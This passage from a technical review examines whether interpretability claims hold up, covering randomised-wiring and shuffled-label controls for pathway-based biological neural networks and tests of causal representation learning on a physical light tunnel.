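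The neurons for each domain were concentrated in certain experts, and the router tended to favour those experts for that domain. But the same experts contained neurons for other domains, so switching off a whole expert could harm several abilities even if the neurons inside it were specialised. This may be one reason most of the sets in Command A+ failed the ablation test, although Zhou and colleagues did not study that model.

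## Neural networks wired after biological pathways

Some designers take a network's modules, and the connections between them, from a biological database. Each module represents a gene or a pathway (a group of molecules that work together in a cell). Researchers train the network to predict a disease or the effect of a drug, then treat its most important modules as clues to the biology. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on such networks, more than half of them about cancer.

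### From a database to a network

One of the earliest and most influential designs is DCell, from 2018, which has hidden units for the terms of the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions arranged from narrow to broad. P-NET, from 2021, applies a similar idea to prostate cancer. It predicts whether a cancer is primary or metastatic (has spread) from the DNA of 1,013 patients. P-NET's designers built it from a database of pathways called Reactome:

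1. Each of 9,229 genes has one unit, which receives three facts about that gene: whether it has a mutation, whether the tumour has extra copies of it, and whether copies are missing.
2. The gene's unit connects only to the pathways that Reactome lists it under.
3. Those pathways connect only to the broader pathways that contain them, and so on. There are 3,073 pathways in all.

A designer can do this by starting with a fully connected layer and multiplying its weights by a mask:

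h = φ((W ⊙ M)x + b)

Here x holds the gene values, h the pathway values, W the adjustable weights and b a constant for each pathway. M has a 1 wherever the database places a gene in a pathway and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and φ is a fixed function. Training can shrink the connections in the database but cannot add new ones.

DCell gives each pathway six units instead of one, so a pathway can carry several signals at once. It also trains the pathways in its middle layers to help predict the outcome directly.

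After training P-NET, its designers used DeepLIFT to score each unit by how much it contributes to the predictions. They interpreted a high score as a sign that the unit's gene or pathway matters in metastasis.

The names of the gene units are well grounded because each unit receives data about only one gene. The names of the pathway units are less so. Each can only receive signals from genes assigned to that pathway, but the training data doesn't include measurements of the pathway's activity, so the unit can learn any combination of those signals that improves the prediction. *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one unit may end up mixing several unrelated signals.

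### Replacing the pathways with random ones

Researchers can test the wiring by assigning genes to pathways at random, while keeping each pathway at its original size, and retraining the network. Others have used the same kind of randomised control on concept names.

Li, Hostallero and Emad (2023), in *Interpretable deep learning architectures for improving drug response prediction performance*, did this for four models that predict how strongly a drug affects cancer cells grown in the laboratory. All four had outperformed ordinary networks in their original studies. Li and colleagues ran 189 experiments, combining 21 models and baselines with three pathway databases and three ways of dividing the data. One division tested the models on new cell lines, another on new drugs, and the third on new pairings of familiar cell lines and drugs.

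For new cell lines and new pairings, the results of three of the four models differed by at most 2% between real and random pathways. The fourth, ConsDeepSignaling, did up to 15% better with real pathways but was much less accurate than the others. An ordinary network given the drugs' chemical structures outperformed all the pathway models on both tasks.

The result for new cell lines is weaker than it looks, because some drugs are far more potent than others in almost any cell. Li and colleagues also tested a baseline that ignores the cells and predicts each drug's average effect. It ranked the drugs almost as well as the best pathway model with comparable inputs, with a correlation of 0.871 against 0.882. Since a model can score this high without any biology, changing the wiring is unlikely to affect the score much. The new pairings are a better test, because the best of these models had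 a typical error 37% lower than the baseline's. Random pathways still did about as well as real ones on that test.

Real pathways did help most of the models that predicted the effects of new drugs from the proteins the drugs act on. Li and colleagues traced this to the number of drug targets in each pathway. In 230 of 332 cases, the real pathway contained more of these targets than a random pathway of the same size, so the random versions had less information for telling drugs apart. The database's advantage is real, but it may have little to do with which genes work together, because well-studied genes probably appear in more pathways and also attract more drug research. A control that preserved both the size of each pathway and the number of pathways each gene belongs to could test this.

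Caranzano and colleagues tested 15 published models, mostly on medical tasks, using 20 random splits of the data for each. Versions with randomised wiring did at least as well as the originals in all 15 cases, and significantly better in three: PathDNN, DeepKEGG and MPVNN. The table shows a selection of the results. AUC and the C-index measure how well a model ranks patients, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The ranges for random wiring cover different ways of randomising the same model.

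| Model | Samples | Measure | Database wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | 1,011 | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| PINNet | 467 | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | 464 | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| BINN | 197 | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937–0.958 |
| PathDNN | 198,929 | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | 112–402 per cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | 172–1,218 per cancer | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

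Random wiring did slightly better in three cases, but these differences may not be real. The 20 divisions of a dataset reuse the same samples, so tests that treat them as separate experiments can exaggerate slight differences. It is harder to dismiss the finding that wiring from the databases did not clearly outperform random wiring in any of the 15 models. Caranzano and colleagues also repeated the randomisation 30 times for five of the models and found that their original random networks were not unusually good.

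Among DeepKEGG's 100 highest-ranked features, 21 were already known to be related to tumours, according to a separate database, compared with 20 for the version with randomised pathways. In PINNet, which predicts Alzheimer's disease, genes with a known link to the disease received significantly higher importance scores than other genes whether the wiring was real or randomised. A model can therefore find familiar disease genes without correct pathways. Those genes may well be relevant, but listing them, as researchers often do, is weak evidence that the model has learned real biology.

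This comparison concerns the genes the models receive as inputs. It can't show whether the pathway units mean anything, because a pathway's name no longer applies once its genes have been replaced.

### Fewer connections

Caranzano and colleagues propose that pathway databases help networks mainly by making them sparse, meaning that most possible connections are missing. PINNet has 8,922 genes and 168 pathways, so a fully connected layer between them would have about 1.5 million weights. With data from only 467 people, a network that large could easily memorise its training examples instead of learning a pattern that holds for new patients. Using the database reduces the layer to 7,095 connections, but choosing 7,095 connections at random would make it equally sparse.

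Even if this is right, the databases might have contributed a particularly good level of sparsity. To check, Caranzano and colleagues trained random networks with 60% to 99% of their connections missing. The database's level did about as well as the best alternative in three of five models and significantly worse in the other two. They chose the best level after seeing the test results, which favours the alternatives, but there is no sign that biological databases have an ideal level.

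The equal scores alone don't establish that sparsity helps, because they would also occur if the wiring made no difference. A comparison with fully connected networks is needed to tell these explanations apart, and such comparisons have had mixed results. Selby and colleagues cite a study in which biologically sparse networks outperformed fully connected ones. In the drug experiments, however, the two models with an explicit pathway layer often did worse than an ordinary network with similar inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that these two models had too few connections. They had more than 100,000 training and test examples, so memorisation was probably less of a danger than in a study of a few hundred patients.

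The number of genes the pathways cover may matter too. PathDNN became less accurate as Li and colleagues removed random pathways from Reactome, and it did much better with one of two smaller databases than with an equally small sample of Reactome. They attribute this partly to the smaller databases' careful curation. But random pathways of the same sizes as those in KEGG, one of the smaller databases, did about as well in PathDNN as KEGG itself, so pathway size and gene coverage seem more likely explanations.

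### Where the real wiring did better

Some studies have found a clear advantage for real biological wiring. In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) trained a network to recognise immune cells whose T cell receptor, a protein that detects foreign substances, had been stimulated. The network generally became less accurate when they shuffled its connections.

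*Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* (Evans, Mills and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts how drugs change the activity of many genes. The model did 24% better on average with the real network of molecular interactions than with a randomised one (95% confidence interval 11.4% to 40.1%), and randomising reduced accuracy in all three experiments. The randomised model still outperformed three standard types of graph network. It may have retained some biological knowledge, because randomising changed the interactions but kept the researchers' choice of molecules.

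A third result conflicts directly with the findings of Caranzano and colleagues. Selby and colleagues report that another group compared P-NET with a randomly connected network and found that the random network performed clearly worse. They also describe a test in which DrugCell, a successor to DCell, did about as well as an opaque network with the same depth and sparsity.

*DeepGAMI* (Chandrashekar, Alatkar and colleagues, 2023) offers weaker support for biological wiring. It used known links between genetic variants and genes, and between genes and the proteins that regulate them, to identify people with schizophrenia. With both genetic variants and gene activity as inputs, balanced accuracy was 86.7% with the biological links and 83.5% without them. With variants alone, it was 84.5% with the links and 79.6% without them. But removing the links also removes the sparsity, so a random network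 with equally few connections might have done as well as the biological one.

Sample size doesn't fully explain why the results differ. Random wiring did as well as real wiring in studies of a few hundred patients, where estimates are imprecise, but also in PathDNN, with nearly 200,000 samples.

The kind of biological network may matter more. Most of the models Caranzano and colleagues tested use lists of the genes in each pathway. Fortelny and Bock, like Evans and colleagues, used networks in which a connection represents a specific interaction, such as one protein regulating another. In the model of drug effects, the route from a drug through its target proteins to a gene also determines which inputs can affect which outputs. Wrong routes should do more damage there than in a model with a single output, where any route from an informative gene to the output may be good enough.

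Researchers also randomise in different ways. Li et al. and Caranzano et al. kept the number of genes in each pathway, but not the number of pathways each gene belongs to. The real wiring could therefore outperform such a control because some genes belong to more pathways than others, rather than because the database has grouped them correctly. Fortelny and Bock preserved the overall structure of their network and found that the shuffled versions still slightly resembled the original.

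### Why equal accuracy does not refute a pathway

A randomly wired network can predict as accurately as one wired from a pathway database, even when the database is entirely correct. Suppose that genes A and B form one pathway and genes C and D form another, but the random network groups A with C and B with D. If a tumour spreads whenever A is damaged, both networks can predict this perfectly from A alone.

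Now suppose that damage to either gene disables its pathway, and that a tumour spreads only if both pathways are disabled. A network with the real groups can detect damage in each pathway and check for both. The control network has one unit for A and C and another for B and D. Let a, b, c and d be the scores that these units pass on when only that gene in the group is damaged. The network adds the two scores and predicts spread if the total is above a threshold t. To be right every time, it needs

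a + d > t and b + c > t, when the damage is in different pathways

a + b ≤ t and c + d ≤ t, when the damage is in the same pathway

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives a + b + c + d > 2t. Adding those in the second gives a + b + c + d ≤ 2t. These can't both be true, so this network must make mistakes, however long it trains.

The pathways were real in both examples, but they affected accuracy only in the second. Many published models also have ordinary layers after the pathways. These layers could learn the combination that the simple control network can't, which would hide the difference again. So if a model is equally accurate with random wiring, its accuracy is no evidence for the database's wiring, though that wiring may still be true.

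A few very informative genes could hide the contribution of the pathways, as gene A did in the first example. Caranzano and colleagues tested for this by removing the most predictive features step by step. The real and random versions remained about equally accurate at every step, so strong individual genes don't seem to be the main explanation. They suggest several others, including that the databases leave out many genes and describe pathways as fixed, although a disease can change them. A pathway that accurately describes healthy cells could therefore describe a tumour poorly.

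### Retraining the same network

A network's importance scores may be wrong even if its pathways are correct, because the scores can depend on the random weights from which training starts. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times with different starting weights. The new networks were about as accurate as the original. Many units kept similar scores, but a significant number did not, and in two of the six layers the original's most important unit usually ranked second. In DTox, a model of drug toxicity, the scores from two training runs could be almost identical (a correlation of 0.98) or almost exactly reversed (−0.98).

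This can happen when two units carry the same information. If pathways P and Q always have equal values, a network that uses 0.9P + 0.1Q gives the same output as one that uses 0.1P + 0.9Q, but P looks more important in the first network and Q in the second.

Fortelny and Bock reproduced the problem in a small simulated network with two interchangeable units. Across training runs, the units' weights had a correlation of −0.79, so one tended to be high when the other was low. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. In their model of immune cells, dropout raised the typical agreement between runs from 0.74 to 0.91.

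Better agreement makes the scores reproducible, but it doesn't show which of two interchangeable routes a cell uses. Dropout makes the network split the weight between them, so the split comes from the training method.

### Scores that come from the wiring

A unit's score can also be the same in every run for a reason unrelated to the disease. A unit that receives signals from many genes has more information than one that receives signals from few, so it may score highly whatever the network is predicting. Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this effect in P-NET with two controls.

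The *deterministic-input* control used altered data in which every gene was mutated and had extra copies in every metastatic cancer, and was normal in every other cancer. Each gene then predicted the outcome perfectly, so any differences between the scores had to come from the network. Some units still scored much higher than others, consistently across about 50 training runs. The units ranked highest on the real data scored far higher with that data than with the control data, but many other units scored no higher.

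The *shuffled-label* control kept the patients' genetic data but assigned the diagnoses at random. The network could no longer predict new patients' diagnoses, but its importance scores still correlated at 0.48 with those from the network trained on the real diagnoses. The control's scores also tended to be higher for units that more of the network's paths lead to or pass through. P-NET already adjusts its scores for each unit's number of direct connections, but this evidently did not remove the effect.

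The correlation with the deterministic-input scores was lower, at 0.25, possibly because shuffling the labels leaves the genetic data intact. A network can make more use of a frequently mutated gene when memorising random diagnoses, so the shuffled-label scores may reflect the data as well as the wiring.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected for these effects by subtracting each unit's average shuffled-label score from its average real score. The gene for the androgen receptor, which responds to male hormones and has a well-established role in prostate cancer, kept a high score. MDM4 also stayed above zero, but TP53 fell below it. TP53 is one of the best-known cancer genes and takes part in many processes, so its original score probably depended heavily on its position in the network. It could still be important in prostate cancer, because subtraction may remove some of the real effect when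 a gene is both well connected and important.

They also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Before the correction, the scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, so many of the same genes and pathways appeared important in each. After it, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. The original similarity came at least partly from the network structure the models shared, though a lower correlation isn't automatically better, because different cancers do share some biology.

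The T cell experiment gives another reason not to judge a model by whether it finds familiar names. Before Fortelny and Bock corrected the scores, the shuffled networks highlighted known regulators of the receptor about as well as the real network did. After they subtracted scores from a control with deterministic inputs, the real network was among the best, and the shuffled networks that matched it were unusually similar to it.

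These checks were rare in 2023. Of 25 biology-inspired models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly, and only one had its interpretations compared with those from shuffled labels.

### What experiments on MDM4 add

The corrected score for MDM4 is evidence that the gene helps P-NET distinguish metastatic from primary cancers more than its place in the network would explain. It does not show that MDM4 contributes to the disease, since metastatic tumours may carry many genetic changes that have no effect on their spread.

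Researchers can test whether a gene has a causal effect by altering it in living cells and seeing whether the cells behave differently. Esser-Skala and Fortelny note that experiments in the original P-NET study supported the importance of MDM4. This makes the MDM4 finding much stronger than a high score alone would.

The experiments provide less support for P-NET's wiring. MDM4 is one of the inputs, and randomised versions of other models found known disease genes about as often as the originals did, so P-NET with random pathways might also have pointed to MDM4. To check whether the pathways helped, researchers could test the highest-ranked genes from the real network and a randomised one in the laboratory, without knowing which network each gene came from. If more of the real network's genes affected the cells, that would suggest the wiring contributed.

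Researchers can also test what a model implies about its internal units. In the model by Evans and colleagues, the oestrogen receptor, a protein that switches genes on and off, was important for predicting the response to one drug. They suggest measuring where the receptor attaches to DNA in treated cells. This would check a step between the drug and its effects, and the model takes those steps from the biological network.

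### Adding connections that are known to be wrong

Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, kept the database's connections and added 100 random ones to each model, whereas a test with random pathways replaces the whole network at once. If a model learns from data which interactions matter, training should shrink the random connections more than the database's.

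They used LEMBAS, a network that simulates how signals pass between molecules in a cell, with one weight for each known interaction. Two of their datasets recorded how macrophages, a type of immune cell, respond to different substances. They generated the third with a version of LEMBAS whose true weights they knew. Training included L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the prediction error:

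total loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

A connection that does little to reduce the error then shrinks towards zero, and a larger λ strengthens this effect. Nordenstorm and colleagues tried three values of λ on each dataset and trained 50 models for each of the nine combinations.

Their measure, the relative residual area, is roughly the average size of the added weights divided by the average size of the database's weights. If the averages were 0.02 and 0.05, it would be 0.4. A value of 0 means that training eliminated the false connections, and 1 means that their weights ended up about as large, on average, as the database's.

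The value was below 1 in seven of the nine combinations, and it generally fell as λ increased. The false and real weights were similar in size at the start and separated during training, so the difference came from the data. Pruning was strongest on the simulated data, where the model had the right form.

The two failures were on the larger macrophage dataset, at the low and medium values of λ, where the model also predicted that dataset best. A researcher who chose λ by accuracy, as is usual, would have chosen a model that relied on made-up interactions as much as on documented ones. Nordenstorm and colleagues suspect that LEMBAS is too simple for real cells and uses whatever connections it has to compensate for what it leaves out.

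They call good performance on this test a "necessary, but insufficient" condition for trusting such a model. A model that can't reject random connections is unlikely to reject mistakes in the database. But because the measure compares averages, a model could shrink most of the true connections and still pass, provided it shrank the false ones more. On the simulated data, models with lower values tended to have weights closer to the true ones, but the correlation was only −0.38.

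The test also can't determine whether a particular connection is real. Training shrinks unneeded connections, including true interactions whose effects another route can reproduce. Random connections are also probably easier to reject than the errors a database is likely to contain, such as an interaction that occurs in liver cells but not in macrophages. A harder test could add documented interactions from other cell types that laboratory measurements have confirmed don't occur in the cells under study.

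## Learning hidden causes and checking them on an optical bench

The designers of P-NET could take their genes and pathways from a database. In other fields, nobody has a list of the relevant variables, or nobody has recorded their values. Causal representation learning tries to recover such variables from raw data, usually images, and work out how they affect one another. Kulkarni, Datta and colleagues (2025) applied it in *ROPES* to simulated images of a robot arm. The joint angles determine what the camera sees, and the method has to recover them without any record of their values. The angles are also causally related, because the arm's task can make the position of one joint depend on another.

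Researchers call the hidden variables factors. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers called components. The encoder succeeds if each component changes with one factor and not with the others. The designer chooses the number of components, but the encoder has to learn from the data what each one represents.

### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose a set of images shows discs that differ only in brightness, z₁, and size, z₂. The two factors are independent, and each has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

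u₁ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

u₂ = −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

This is a rotation by about 37 degrees. The variance of each new variable is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Since they are Gaussian, they are independent, so u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂.

A disc with brightness 1 and size 2 has u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1. A model built on u₁ and u₂ can draw the same disc by first undoing the rotation:

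z₁ = 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂

z₂ = 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂

The two models produce the same images equally often, so they are observationally equivalent, and no number of images can distinguish them. But if the disc becomes one unit brighter, u₁ rises to 2.8 and u₂ falls to 0.4, so changing one property of the disc changes both components. A rotation by any other angle would fit the images just as well.

The problem is easy to see with Gaussian factors, because rotating them doesn't change their joint distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that the problem is general. For any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix all the factors without changing their distribution. A method trained only on the images therefore cannot distinguish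 the true factors from the mixtures. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method then needs correct assumptions about both the model and the data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They used six methods that were prominent at the time, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting. Each method was a version of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them, with an added penalty meant to keep those numbers independent. How well a model separated the factors depended more on its settings and starting point than on the method, and the researchers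 found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because later methods use more than a single collection of unlabelled images.

### What interventions add

Suppose someone makes a second set of images in which the discs are one unit brighter on average and nothing else has changed. Some discs are more common in the second set than in the first. The logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies is

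z₁ − 0.5

A network can estimate this ratio by learning to tell the two sets apart, without knowing the brightness of any disc. In the rotated model, the same quantity is

0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂ − 0.5

The ratio depends on one component in the correct model and on two in the rotated one. A method that requires each intervention to show up in a single component will therefore reject the rotated model.

Kulkarni and colleagues use a theorem based on this idea, which Varıcı and others proved. It guarantees that a method can recover a factor under three conditions:

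- Every combination of factor values is possible, even if some are rare.
- The factors determine the image completely and smoothly, and different values always give different images.
- There are two sets of images from two different interventions on the factor. Each intervention cuts the factor off from its usual causes and draws its values from a new distribution, and the two distributions differ enough.

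The two sets then differ only in the distribution of that factor, so the log ratio depends on that factor alone. According to the theorem, if an encoder meets this requirement perfectly and a second network can reconstruct the images from the encoder's components, one of those components depends only on the chosen factor. The causal relations between the factors can take almost any form.

The component doesn't have to equal the factor. A joint angle of 20 degrees might come out as 40, as −20, or on an unevenly stretched scale. Many theorems of this kind also don't fix the order of the components, so someone has to find out which one is brightness and which is size. For many purposes these ambiguities are as harmless as the choice of zero line in the pneumonia model. But a stretched scale matters to someone who wants to know how many degrees a joint has moved.

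Other methods get extra information from images of several environments in which the factors have different distributions. One method needs 2n + 1 environments if n factors vary between them (eleven for five factors). Still others use paired measurements of the same scene, such as a photograph and a sensor reading, and look for what the two have in common. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, treat many of these settings as cases of one idea, that something about the hidden causes stays the same across the datasets.

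These guarantees assume unlimited data and perfect training, so researchers also have to test the methods. On the simulated robot arm, the angles Kulkarni and colleagues recovered correlated strongly with the true ones. A leading method trained on labelled images needed many labels to do better. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports recovering the exact causal graph of four on-off variables from 10,000 computer-generated images of balls and a seesaw. Both teams controlled how a computer drew the images, which made the theory's assumptions easier to satisfy.

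### The light tunnel

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a physical light tunnel, a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end. The light passes through two rotating polarisers, filters that block light depending on its direction of vibration, and then reaches a camera. The experimenters can set five inputs, which are the true factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. Sensors also record the light's intensity at three positions, the electric current the source draws, and the polariser angles.

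Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lights, until the camera overexposes. The polarisers let through a fraction of the light close to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles, plus a small constant because they never block all of it. When the angles differ by 60 degrees, about a quarter as much light gets through as when they are equal.

The dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, so turning both polarisers by 10 degrees would not change it. The two angles could not be identified from the dimming alone, but reflections from the polarisers' frames leave a halo around the edge of the image that reveals each angle separately. To confirm that the images contain enough information, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 labelled images. It predicted the inputs for new images with an R² of 0.976.

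A computer set the inputs according to causal relations that the researchers had written. In the data for two of the methods, for example, changing one input could change the average value of another. These relations are artificial, and only the process that turns the inputs into images and sensor readings is real. The experiment therefore tests a method's assumptions about how images arise from their causes, but not its assumptions about how causes in nature affect one another.

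Gamella and colleagues repeated each test with a simulator that produced noise-free images and sensor readings from the same inputs. They also checked their code on synthetic data like that used in the methods' original papers, and two of the teams that developed the methods helped them.

### Three methods, mostly failures

The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, uses interventions. The researchers gave it 10,000 images taken without an intervention and another 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the average of one input. They scored it by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different component to make the correlations as strong as possible, then averages their absolute values. They also counted the errors in the causal graph the method inferred.

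The second method, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of images in which the factors change over time. Its training data also include which input, if any, the experimenters have just reset. It assigns a group of components to each factor, and the researchers measured how well each group predicted every factor.

| Method and measure | Best value | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
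| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: R² for a factor from its own components | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a factor from other components | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images but failed on real ones, where five training runs gave very different causal graphs. Changing its settings didn't help, as its average recovery score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations. CITRIS failed on both kinds of image.

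The third method, multiview learning, looks for what two measurements of the same scene share. The camera image depends on all five inputs, while the electric current and the first two light sensors depend only on the colours. When the method compared the image with these readings, it consistently recovered the colours, even though different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of the theory. Comparing the image with the reading of one polariser's angle should have been easier, because that reading is almost a direct copy of the angle, but the method failed to recover either angle. The results on simulated images were similar.

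Gamella and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that all the methods "fail to recover" the causes. After discussions with Locatello and others, they changed this to "fail to consistently recover". The second wording is fairer because the multiview method recovered the colours.

### Why the methods may have failed

The contrastive method assumes in practice that the inputs determine the image exactly. In the real tunnel, the light source flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds its own noise. The relative strength of the noise also changes with the polariser angles. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise, perhaps because noise makes the interventions harder to detect.

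This is plausible but not certain, because the simulator smooths out some of the fine detail in the halo, so noise is not the only difference between the real and simulated images. If the method also failed on simulated images with realistic noise added, the case for noise would be much stronger.

The other two methods did about as badly without noise, so noise can't be their main problem. When Gamella and colleagues trained the multiview method's image encoder on labelled data, it recovered the polariser angles with an R² of 0.993. The encoder can therefore extract the angles from the images, but it didn't learn to do this when trained to find what two measurements share. The researchers suggest that the colours are easier to find because a digital image already stores red, green and blue separately.

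They have no clear explanation for the poor result of CITRIS, which had done well on several visually complex synthetic datasets. They did leave out one step of the original procedure, which uses the true factors to choose the best version of the model during training. This seems reasonable because nobody would know the true factors in a real application, and checks during training showed no sign that the omission had led them to choose a worse version.

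### When a high score is misleading

Other researchers have questioned the scores themselves. In the disc example, each rotated component has a correlation of 0.8 with one factor, so the rotated model gets an MCC of 0.8 even though both components mix brightness with size. A regression on both components recovers each factor perfectly, with an R² of 1. A high R² of this kind shows that the components contain the information, but not that the model has separated it.

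Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found that a model that mixed its factors could still reach an MCC of 0.97 if the factors were strongly correlated. Even random numbers scored 0.83 when there were half as many components as images. The number of components hardly affects the score for the light tunnel, where the contrastive method had five components and thousands of images. But the inputs were correlated, so the score of 0.891 on simulated images could overstate how well the method separated them.

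Correlated factors also make it hard to tell whether a component carries information it shouldn't. In a simulation in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a component that measured one factor almost perfectly also predicted two others, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80, because the three were causally related. Similarly, in the light tunnel, the component shared by the camera and light sensors should have contained only the colours, but it predicted the angle of the second polariser with an R² of about 0.6. The component meant to represent that angle usually predicted it with an R² of about 0.4.

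Yao and colleagues propose testing instead whether the component still depends on this factor once the values of all the other factors are known. Their measure, T-MEX, counts the cases in which the result differs from what the theory predicts, so 0 is best. The good component in their simulation averaged a T-MEX of 0.12. When they mixed other factors into it, the R² for its own factor fell only from 0.998 to 0.94, but T-MEX rose to 2. The mixed component also gave more biased estimates of the effect of one variable on another.

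They then tried the measure on real videos of ants, from an experiment that had randomly exposed some of them to a treatment. The models had to recognise when the ants groomed one another, so that researchers could estimate the treatment's effect on grooming. Among models that were more than 80% accurate, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave significantly less biased estimates than those with a T-MEX of 1. This supports the measure, but the models had learned to recognise grooming from labelled examples, so the result is not evidence that a method can find hidden causes without labels.

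### Later tests with known causes

Methods have also performed poorly outside the tunnel. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested four methods on realistic computer-generated images of physical processes, such as a cylinder compressing a spring. The best had an average MCC of 0.58, while a network trained on the true factors reached 0.99. Another method had an R² of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.43. It captured nearly all the information but did not separate it into individual factors, because it was not designed to separate them.

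The scenes did not satisfy all of the methods' assumptions. For example, the best method needs at least 2n + 1 environments, but the data contained only four. The method's score clearly improved when Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough environments. In another test, giving the method the wrong environment labels hurt its performance more than reducing the number of environments. A researcher who knows that the assumptions hold can therefore expect better results. In the light tunnel, however, Gamella and colleagues had followed each method's assumptions about the factors, and two of the methods still failed on noise-free images.

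Several later studies use the light tunnel for an easier task, in which the model receives the variables instead of finding them in images. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same benchmark data to predict a light sensor's reading from the colours. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, use the tunnel to test predictions after an intervention has changed how the system behaves. *CDFM* (2026) describes a model trained only on synthetic data that still did well at identifying which of the tunnel's variables affect which.

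Even with the variables given, finding the causal relations can be difficult. *EML-CD* (2026) searches for formulas that connect six variables from the polariser experiment. Its most accurate version, which also used interventions, proposed no false connections but found only a third of the true ones. A version that allowed more complicated formulas found none. A method that starts from images must also identify the variables.

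### Moving the factors by hand

The light tunnel makes a more direct test possible. An experimenter can turn up the red light, leave the other four inputs alone, take another photograph and see which components change. Doing the same for each input gives a table of responses. For the discs, the changes in the two components would be:

| Change to the disc | Correct model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
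| One unit brighter | 1, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| One unit larger | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.8 |

The two models fit the original images equally well, but this test distinguishes them. A different scale or order would not matter, because each factor would still change only one component. In a real tunnel, the experimenter would have to average several photographs to reduce the noise and repeat the test from different starting points, because a component might respond correctly in dim light but not in bright light.

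Gamella and colleagues came close to this in their evaluation of CITRIS. They collected 1,000 extra images with all five inputs set independently and at random, which removed the correlations between them. Correlation between factors therefore can't explain why a group of components predicted a factor it was not assigned to, so the R² of 0.620 in the table reflects a failure to separate the factors. Researchers who can't set the causes themselves have to correct for such correlations statistically, as T-MEX does.

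In the tunnel, the researchers know the true value of every factor and can compare it with the model component that is supposed to represent it. None of the earlier tests combined a change in the real system with a measurement inside the model. Correcting a concept score changes only the model, and Mexico's school subsidy changed the real system but left the parents' preferences unobserved.

The same approach can expose models that predict well for the wrong reasons. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested general-purpose forecasting models on data from the light tunnel and a similar wind tunnel, where setting the controls at random reveals their true effects. When the red light changed, forecasts for a colour sensor moved by only 60% to 80% of the true effect. When a fan's speed changed in the wind tunnel, forecasts for air pressure moved by 20% to 50% of the true effect.

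### Systems whose causes are unknown

Gamella and colleagues warn that a method's failure in the tunnel is much more informative than its success. A method that can't recover five known inputs from simple images will probably struggle with anything harder, but one that can might still fail elsewhere.

The most important assumption is that each control changes exactly one factor. A drug meant to block one protein may also affect several others, and a method that assumes a single target could then combine them into one component. The theorem also doesn't cover factors that nobody has intervened on. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the camera, lighting and background fixed so that only the joints varied, but a biologist can't hold everything else in a cell constant.

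It may also be unclear what the right factors are. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electric circuit with four quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current together determine the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A model that recovers only temperature and current has lost no information, although someone who expected four factors would think it had missed half of them. In the tunnel, the right factors are the five controls, but natural systems don't come with a list of controls.

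Researchers can still repeat an intervention on an unfamiliar system and check whether the same component responds each time. They can also hold back some interventions during training and see whether the model predicts their effects. These tests would catch many bad models, including ones whose components change between training runs, but they would not establish that a component represents a single cause. If a drug always changes two proteins together, one component can follow both and respond to the drug every time.
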